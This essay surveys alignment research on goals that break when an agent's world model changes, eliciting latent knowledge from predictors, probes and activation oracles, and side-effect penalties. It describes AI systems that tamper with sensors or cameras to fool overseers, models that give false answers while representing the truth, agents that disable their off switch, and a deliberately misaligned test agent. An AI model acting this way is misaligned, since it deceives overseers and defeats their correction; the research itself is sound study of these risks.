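In a merger, a distinction in the old model vanishes from the new one. Suppose an agent with Newton's physics has to keep a statue at absolute rest, and then learns relativity, which doesn't distinguish absolute rest from steady motion. De Blanc's method would give all the merged states the average of their old values, so the goal would no longer affect any choice. That is reasonable if people cared only about absolute rest, but it is a bad mistake if they wanted the statue to stay on its plinth.

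A new model can also merge things that really are different. If a new greenhouse model stopped distinguishing borehole water from rainwater, a goal that penalised using borehole water would have nothing to refer to. The remedy is to keep the old variable in the new model.

In a replacement, the old term has no counterpart in the new model. Pärnpuu's example is a medieval designer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to eradicate witches. No bridge law connects witches to bacteria. If the designer had also given the machine the aim of reducing disease, that part of its goal would survive, but a goal that mentioned only witches would not show what to do next.

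De Blanc's procedure can't show that a counterpart is missing. The probabilities in each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to some old state, however poor the match. If the old model divides people into witches and others, φ has to place everyone somewhere between the two. A large remaining mismatch might serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't specify how large it would have to be.

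Pärnpuu also draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to discuss theories that use the same word for different concepts. Newton and Einstein both gave good accounts of how the planets move, but Feyerabend held that their concepts have no logical relation to each other. This need not be a serious problem for most goals. At everyday speeds, Newton's mass and Einstein's agree almost perfectly, so a goal about kilograms of tomatoes still works after the change of theory. The problem arises only if the agent can act in conditions where the two differ noticeably.

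### What to do when the old goal is not enough

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends keeping the value and changing what it refers to. If something people value turns out to consist of certain parts, then by default they should value those parts as they valued the whole. In its example, people who care about warmth for its own sake learn that heat is disordered motion. This discovery doesn't require them to conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, because water with fast-moving molecules is still warm.

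The default becomes less clear if people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing. It fails altogether for someone who had concluded that the valuable thing was caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. Looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, would be absurd. Arbital suggests going back to the good feelings about warmth that preceded the mistaken theory and connecting them to the new physics.

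Arbital acknowledges that consistency alone doesn't favour rescue. An agent that has stopped valuing warmth is as stable as one that values molecular motion, and neither wants to become the other. The argument for rescue is addressed to people who haven't yet decided and would rather not end up valuing nothing. It works better for people than for machines, because a person can return to feelings that predate the theory. A controller whose whole goal is a function of caloric has nothing to return to unless its designers also recorded why they wanted caloric.

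Franklin and colleagues put more weight on continued learning. They want an AI system to extend a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call this concept extrapolation and consider retraining on new data essential for it. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm for such cases that uses unlabelled data from the new environment. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check.

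An agent can also use a split to decide when to be careful. The controller could compare plans under both translations of its tomato goal. If the same plan is best under both, it can go ahead. If the best plans differ, as they do over misting, it can ask the grower or avoid the disputed plan. Arbital likewise recommends asking the programmers rather than maximising an average over the possible meanings. The hard part is deciding which translations to include, since someone can always contrive one that changes the ranking, such as one that ignores tomatoes picked on Tuesdays. After a replacement, there may be no sensible translations to compare.

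Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, had earlier ranked the possible effects of an ontological crisis in a table that Pärnpuu reproduces. Armstrong saw little danger in a goal so scrambled that the agent can't influence it, and the greatest danger in one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard for people to detect. This is a reason to run a check whenever the model changes, since an agent with a subtly altered goal may behave normally for some time.

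Another response is to accept that the old goal was partly undefined. On this view, designers who knew nothing of neutrons had no preference about carbon-14 for the agent to discover. People's goals may also be partly undefined. People usually treat persons and pains as basic, and use physics where it improves a prediction without working out which arrangements of particles count as a person. This works as long as new cases resemble old ones. Pärnpuu asks what a health-care system that defines humans biologically should do with a patient who has a computer chip in the brain and artificial limbs. The old definition may have no single correct translation, in which case someone has to make a new decision.

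This seems right about many refinements, but it doesn't justify treating the undefined part as worthless. If the controller ignores the difference between sound and mouldy tomatoes because its goal doesn't cover it, the controller will mist the plants and let the mould spread. The new variable is then one more attribute missing from the objective, even though the agent's model now contains it.

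## Tying a goal to the world instead of to the model

De Blanc's procedure repairs a goal after the agent's model has changed. Ideally, designers could write "keep the plants healthy" once and have it refer to the plants, whatever model the controller later learned. They would then have to define the goal by something other than the variables of one particular model.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

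A goal about sensor readings still applies if the agent's model changes, but it rewards the agent for tampering with its sensors. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that several kinds of agent, including those that maximise an observed reward, would use it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model from its history of actions and observations, and then applies its utility function to the states that the model infers. If h is the history, q the learned model and z a possible sequence of hidden states in q, the utility of the history is

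u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Suppose the greenhouse controller infers the water level in the neighbours' wells from a gauge, and its goal is to keep that level high. If the controller taped a picture of a full well over the gauge, the reading would change, but the level it infers would not, because the history h includes that action. The controller would also lose information it needs to keep the real level up.

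One of Hibbard's examples shows the value of that information. A switch in the environment keeps its setting for four steps, then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the delusion box on, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

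Hibbard gives two such examples but no proof covering a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to keep its sensors working.

A more serious limit is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't name the model's variables. Hibbard has them provide a specification instead, such as a description or a set of pictures, which an algorithm then matches to something in the learned model. In another of his examples, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Other specifications might fit several variables or none, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match.

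Hibbard assumes that the matching algorithms exist, and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. These assumptions are easy to accept for a model with three switches, but another of his specifications, "John Smith is healthy", is much harder to match to anything inside a large neural network. Model-based utility removes a reason to tamper with sensors, but it doesn't explain how to find the right variable in the model.

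### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than matching, because the variables people value belong to their own models. The argument has four premises:

1. People value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not the raw data from their senses.
2. They value how these things really are, and not their own estimates of them.
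3. These things are variables in people's models of the world, and some of them may match nothing in reality.
4. An AI system that predicts better than people do will use a different model, which may not contain those variables.

The AI's predictions may be wrong if it plans with the human model, but its own model may lack the variables that the function it is supposed to maximise takes as inputs.

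The first two premises are hard to deny. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks a world lower only if its pictures show mass graves, so the AI may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news. People also value things they will never find out about. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system would care if the engraver left it off, even if they would never find out.

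This also limits what an AI can learn by watching people. A person's choices depend on their estimates and on what they can affect, so the AI can't learn from those choices how much the person values the happiness of strangers whom their choices won't affect.

Wentworth's example for the third premise is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A reviewer of the post replies that people have a range of hypotheses rather than one fixed model, and that a utility function can be defined for all of them at once. Let r give the value of each state in a coarse model, and let each detailed hypothesis have a map ι from its states to the coarse ones. The value of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)), whichever hypothesis turns out to be true.

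This has the same form as a goal u(φ(w)) over a partial model, but with a separate map for each hypothesis. It works well if atoms turn out to have parts, since diamonds are still diamonds in the coarse model. It can even work if ghosts turn out not to exist, provided the coarse model allows for there being none. But the coarse model never changes, so the method can't handle a discovery that doesn't fit that model.

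The fourth premise is partly a question of fact. Wentworth accepts that some human variables match something in the world. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien would notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth and Lorell point to further signs of agreement. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean. Researchers find apparent human concepts inside neural networks, and can successfully merge parts of different networks. This evidence makes the premise doubtful for trees and diamonds, but bears less on concepts that people dispute, such as fairness.

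### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the AI's model contains a matching variable, someone still has to find it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's locks and machines. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video the camera will record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but the people see only a diamond on its pedestal.

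Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They contrast two reporters that training might produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor tracks what is at each point in space. The translator looks through those points for the diamond.
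- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Developers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand, and on those scenes the translator and the simulator give the same answers. They differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is when the question matters. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse by favoring the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 scenes, a perfect translator gets 20 answers marked wrong, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets none marked wrong.

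This resembles human evaluators seeing only part of what an AI agent did, except that here the machine contains the missing information. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of remedies and, for each one, look for a bad reporter that it would fail to rule out.

| Remedy | Reason to expect translation | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The person who planned the tampering labels the scene | The planner knows things that an observer would miss | It reasons as well as any person could, and fails only where no person has the relevant knowledge |
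| AI assistants first teach people more science | People can then label harder scenes | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computing than training the predictor did |
| People adopt whatever model predicts best | They can use the same knowledge as the predictor | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber" |
| Training penalises complex reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole human model | For a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
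| Training penalises slow reporters | A simulator has to reason through the human model for each question | That reasoning may be quick for the scenes used in training |

The third remedy brings back the pointers problem, because people who adopted the best model might no longer be able to say where the diamond was.

Another remedy penalises a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The theft comes before the video that hides it, so a translator could answer earlier than a simulator. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is hacked, the predictor can establish that no person will see a theft, but not yet whether one will happen. A reporter would then be faster than an honest one if it answered "safe" as soon as it could show either that the diamond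 is safe or that people will think so.

These counterexamples show only that a bad reporter is possible. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they want a method that works however capable the predictor becomes. They still consider the penalty on slow reporters worth exploring. They could not say whether mismatched concepts made up half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth of it.

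Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of scenes with identical video. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answers for both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter could still earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish real safety from apparent safety by looking at the mechanism behind the prediction.

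### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tested related methods on language models, whose activations (the numbers a network computes internally) they can record. Many of these methods use a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched, without using labelled answers, for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

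*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) ran a more direct test, training models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the correct answers on prompts with it. A model can therefore represent the correct answer in a form that a probe can read, even when its output is false.

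*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) is less encouraging. It applied such methods to data in which some feature other than truth was highly prominent. All the prompting and probing methods it studied did worse, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The paper concludes that earlier tests, which used idealised data, may have been too optimistic. In the vault example, "what a person would believe" could easily be such a feature.

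The closest existing thing to a reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples for four models, the largest of known size with 70 billion parameters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. It also warns that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text alone. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, since it gives the answer an outside reader of the text would give.

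*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a way to check for this. A separate network reconstructs the input text from the activations, and an ordinary language model then answers the same questions from that text. If the language model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's score isn't evidence that it revealed anything beyond the text.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model behave as though a better evaluator were assessing it. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It received 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they tested the model with prompts describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case absent from its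 training. The model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions.

The model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three, a difference the average doesn't show. Harris and colleagues present the work as a small proof of concept. Everyone agrees on what makes a sum correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method would work for a model whose concepts differ from people's.

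### Natural latents

The experiments assume the model contains something to translate. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions that guarantee this, and the same conditions let a goal about temperature carry over when the model changes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent variable.

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), so Λ accounts for everything the two parts share.
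- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either part alone reveals Λ.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, but the main theorem requires only one condition from each of two variables. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The reason is the same as for temperature in the gas.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ has a precise bound. Let ε₁ be the information, in bits, that the two parts still share once Λ is known. Let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing one part. Then

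H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Suppose one agent's model uses the bias, while another's records only whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is 0. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a guess between two equally likely results. Treating the two batches separately in the proof reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

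A goal that heads should be more common can therefore be transferred from the second agent to the first with little loss, but a goal that the bias should be 0.7 can't be transferred from the first to the second, because a bias of 0.9 would also produce a majority of heads.

The average error is small, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6 per cent of the range. For a perfectly fair coin, the majority is uncertain by almost a full bit. If nearly fair coins were the easiest to obtain, an optimiser that could choose the coin would pick one from this part of the range, where the translation is least reliable.

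Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one over two parts of the world must be a quantity that can be determined from either part alone, and the two parts must be independent given that quantity. The water table could come close for two neighbours' wells, if each well shows the water table's level and the wells otherwise vary independently. But how much one neighbour minds losing the water may leave no trace in the other's well or house, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it over those parts of the world.

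The theorem also requires the agents to make matching predictions about X₁ and X₂, which limits its use because designers often want an AI that predicts better than they do. It guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### An argument against a fully automatic method

Designers might hope for an algorithm that finds any human concept in any good predictor. One informal argument tries to show that no such algorithm could come with a safety guarantee. It begins with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an easy set of cases that people can answer perfectly. The algorithm receives answers from the easy set and a suitable predictor, and returns a reporter with two properties:

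- It is conservative, meaning that it never answers yes when the truth is no.
- It is helpful, meaning that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Because the reporter's yes answers are always right, designers can add those cases to the easy set and run the algorithm again with a new predictor. Each round adds at least one case. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only when it has found every case whose true answer is yes. Designers would then have extended the concept from a narrow set of easy answers to every case.

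How a concept extends to strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. To stop applying "healthy" to the mirror-image dog but keep applying "diamond" to the mirror-image diamond, an algorithm would need information about people's values. It is unclear where that information could have come from, since the training data contained only answers to factual questions.

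Critics deny several premises. They argue that the question should cover only cases with a clear answer, as Christiano and colleagues require in what they call the narrow version of their problem. The process would then never reach the cases that depend on values. Critics also argue that a reporter can answer "ambiguous", and a planner can stick to plans where the answer is clearly yes. Finally, they argue that the process might stop early, at a set of cases that safely follow from the easy ones.

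Defenders of the argument reply that recognising a clear case, or knowing when to stop, already requires knowledge of people's values. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog's case was clear. This is a good reply to anyone who claims a perfect guarantee, but it is much weaker against a reporter that gives no answer about anything unusual. Such a reporter would reject some harmless plans, but it wouldn't need information about why the mirror image matters.

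The argument also assumes that a suitable predictor is available at every round, but its proponents have no theory of when one is. They haven't proved that the process would reach every case, and they describe their work as a search for an impossibility result. Even a proof wouldn't rule out people studying a model piece by piece and finding their own concepts in it.

### When models do not converge on a concept

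If different models don't converge on a concept of plant health, the controller's predictor may have no single variable for it. A translator would then have to assemble health from thousands of lower-level quantities. That could easily be more complex than simulating the grower's opinion, so a penalty on complexity would favour the wrong reporter.

One response is to aim at a substitute for the concept. *Why Agent Foundations?* calls for definitions that hold up under strong optimisation. Its example is a device that must not leak secrets by radio. If engineers ensure only that the signal is uncorrelated with the secrets, an adversary may still recover them with more complex statistics, but a signal that shares no information with the secrets is safe against any adversary. If nobody can define human values this precisely, the essay suggests looking for a precise definition of a substitute,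 such as "do what I mean". The substitute would face the same test, though, because the AI's model might also lack a variable for what a person means.

*On Goal-Models* proposes representing a goal as a detailed model of how the world should be, rather than as a function that scores every possible state. A commenter argues that this would help when something people valued turns out not to exist, because the model would also record how the parts of the goal relate and why, so the surviving parts could guide the goal's repair. The essay calls the idea inchoate and gives no procedure for making such repairs.

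A more modest option is to ask the machine only about things on which models probably converge. Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to unambiguous questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal, even for a very powerful system. The controller would report the level of the wells and the state of the roots, and the grower would decide whether the plants were healthy. This leaves the disputed concept to the grower, but it limits the controller to plans whose effects the grower can judge from such answers.

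## Penalising changes the goal did not ask for

A controller with no concept of groundwater might still spare it if it changed as little as possible while growing the tomatoes. Researchers have tried to build this restraint into the reward. At each step the agent receives

r − λ · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s departs from s′, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Designers don't have to list what the agent should leave alone, but they do have to choose a baseline, a measure and a weight.

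Penalising changes the goal did not ask for is a softer version of holding every omitted attribute fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when those attributes are fixed, gains in a proxy are real gains. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out too much. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent crossing a room, which can walk around a vase, with one making an omelette, which has to break eggs. With a suitable weight λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

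### Three baselines and how each goes wrong

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the environment. In a test called Sushi, Krakovna and colleagues placed an agent in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. Once the diner eats the dish, nobody can restore the states that contained it, and the agent is penalised for this loss. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, a fault called interference. A greenhouse controller with this baseline would have a reason to stop the grower from selling the tomatoes.

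The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

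*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised only once for moving the vase, in the same step that earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and after that it will break even if the agent does nothing. Designers therefore use the model to simulate what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing, and compare the results.

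Running the branches forward still misses some effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would be intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues had favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended the inaction baseline.

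Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo effects of the agent's earlier actions. People would welcome closing the door, because they didn't want the draught, but not putting the vase back, because they wanted it off the belt. A measure of change contains no information about which effects people wanted, so no choice of baseline can be right in both cases.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so a stepwise penalty doesn't count coffee the agent spills. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but think such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. In the greenhouse, doing nothing could mean leaving the heating on in January or switching it off.

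### Three measures

Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It equals γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get there, and 0 if it can never get there. The discount factor γ is at most 1. Relative reachability, the 2018 measure, is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

States that become easier to reach don't count.

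Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. The designers supply n auxiliary reward functions, which need not include anything people want. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total reward the agent can get under the i-th function after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) is

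(λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Turner and colleagues expected the ability to pursue one goal to be correlated with the ability to pursue others. Spilled paint, for example, hampers every goal that involves a clean floor. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many random goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, so designers who discover a mistake in the objective can still correct it.

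The future-task method of 2020 adds a reward instead of a penalty. It supposes that the agent will receive a second task after the present one, to reach some state x chosen at random. A reference agent that has done nothing so far receives the same task. If nothing in the environment is random, and the two agents need n and n′ steps, the extra reward at the end of the present task is

λ Σ F(x) · γ^max(n, n′),

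where F(x) is the probability of task x. The slower agent determines the reward, so the agent gains nothing by keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway. This removes the reason to save the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such an environment, no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing. They also show that the method then creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

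### A flowerpot on a small grid

In a grid with two rows and three columns, an agent starts in the top left square and has to reach the top right one. A flowerpot stands in the square between them and breaks if the agent enters. The straight path takes two steps, the detour through the bottom row takes four, and the agent loses 1 point per step.

The agent can stand in five squares while the pot is intact and in six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all 11 from the start but only six after it breaks the pot. Relative reachability is therefore 5/11 after the break, and it stays at 0 on the detour. The inaction baseline penalises the agent on both steps of the straight path, for a total of 10λ/11, so the detour is better if λ is above 2.2. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent only once, so the detour is better only if λ is above 4.4.

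The future-task method gives a reward of λ for finishing with the pot intact and 6λ/11 for finishing with it broken, a difference of 5λ/11 again. Attainable utility gives the same figure if there is one auxiliary goal for each state. But if the only auxiliary goal were to stand in the bottom left square, whether or not the pot is broken, there would be no penalty for breaking the pot.

Now suppose a second pot stands in the middle of the bottom row, so the agent has to break one of them. The model has 20 states, and the agent can reach 18 from the start, 11 after breaking one pot and 6 after breaking both. The relative reachability penalty rises from 7/20 to 12/20 when the second pot breaks. Earlier methods considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Their penalty reaches its maximum when the first pot breaks, so the agent has no reason to spare the second.

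### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues found this last fault in their 2018 experiments. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every push was irreversible, but only one direction wedged the box permanently in a corner. Agents using the return-to-baseline measure wedged the box under all three baselines, while agents using relative reachability or attainable utility almost always chose the better direction.

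In 2019, Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds to compare the design choices. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a vase back after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
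| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

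The off-switch test shows why attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue more goals than one that accepts it, so penalising only losses doesn't discourage disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern under the inaction baseline, but noted that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

The test also shows why the forward runs matter. If a goal rewards the agent for staying on and γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch, which actually changes the value by 250.

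Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results in the crate test. If most goals were unrelated, designers would need to draw an enormous number before one happened to protect the crate. The result therefore supports the idea that goals are correlated, at least in small grids.

In the 2020 future-task experiments, an agent had to collect two coins without pushing boxes into positions it could not reverse. It caused 2 side effects per episode with either no extra reward or a reward for being able to return to the start, and none with the future-task reward. With three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Using a neural network to approximate it, the agent caused 1.04 side effects on average, compared with 3 with no extra reward. In the Sushi environment, comparison with the reference agent reduced the approximate version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05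 per episode.

Grids like these have few states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, based on the Game of Life. The agent moves through a grid with billions of possible states and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, but it can also disturb green patterns that its reward ignores. The paper noted that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

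In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress the agent's view into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They measured side effects as the distance between the final green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
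|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects more in two of the tasks where little moved by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, so attainable utility had an advantage in the changing environment. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. Adding more auxiliary goals also made the results worse, which surprised them because it had improved results in small grids.

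### Choosing the weight

Agents stop doing their task when the penalty weight λ is too high. In SafeLife, the agent eventually stopped moving. In the 2019 gridworlds, the penalty was scaled so that losing every auxiliary goal subtracted λ from the reward. Finishing the task ended the episode and so lost them all, which made finishing worth 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

Researchers have since found the same problem in a wider range of agents. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. It recommends penalising only actions, never omissions, and pairing each penalty with credit for the right behaviour. This approach, combined with some examples of good behaviour and a penalty schedule that changed during training, consistently gave high success and almost no violations.

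Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while a language-model agent works. They replace the auxiliary goals with a set of overseers, such as smaller models or simple rules, that score each proposed action and a safe default action. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. After each action, the weight changes by

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α),

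where ℓ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate that designers will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one.

As long as a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on a safe default, the average loss is guaranteed to approach α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Overman and Bayati tested the method on coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent and on text games that record ethical violations, and the violation rates came close to their targets. But the guarantee covers only recorded losses. If nobody measures the water table, every day of pumping counts as harmless and λ keeps falling.

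### Whether a penalty can protect what the model omits

In the gridworld and SafeLife experiments, the things at risk were part of the environment's state. The task reward did not depend on the vase or the green cells, but the measure of change could register them. These experiments therefore show that a penalty can protect things missing from the objective, but provide no direct evidence that it can protect things missing from the model.

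A short argument suggests that a penalty can't protect those:

1. A penalty computed in a partial model depends on the world only through what the model represents.
2. Some harms leave everything the model represents unchanged.
3. So the penalty doesn't count those harms.

The argument is valid, and the greenhouse satisfies its second premise. Watering from the borehole and watering from the rain tank lead to the same model state, so any measure computed from that state gives both plans the same penalty, whatever the baseline and λ.

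Turner and colleagues' own guarantee has the same limit. They prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then the best total it can achieve changes by no more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97 and k = 3, this is 2.9 out of a possible 33. "Any reward function" includes the true one, even if nobody has written it down, but only if it depends on nothing except the states in the model. In the greenhouse model, the controller can stop pumping and return to exactly the state it started from. In the world, the water table is lower.

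A penalty that covers only some of the relevant variables can make things worse. Suppose the designers add the level of the rain tank to the model but still leave out the water table. Using the borehole costs £1 a day more in electricity, so without a penalty the controller uses the tank. A penalty on changes in the tank level, worth £2 a day, would make it switch to the borehole and lower the water table, which the penalty doesn't cover.

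A penalty on lost options might protect the groundwater without referring to it, because few things are truly separate. If the borehole runs dry, the controller can no longer water the plants or pursue any other goal that needs water. This reasoning is often right, but it depends on several conditions.

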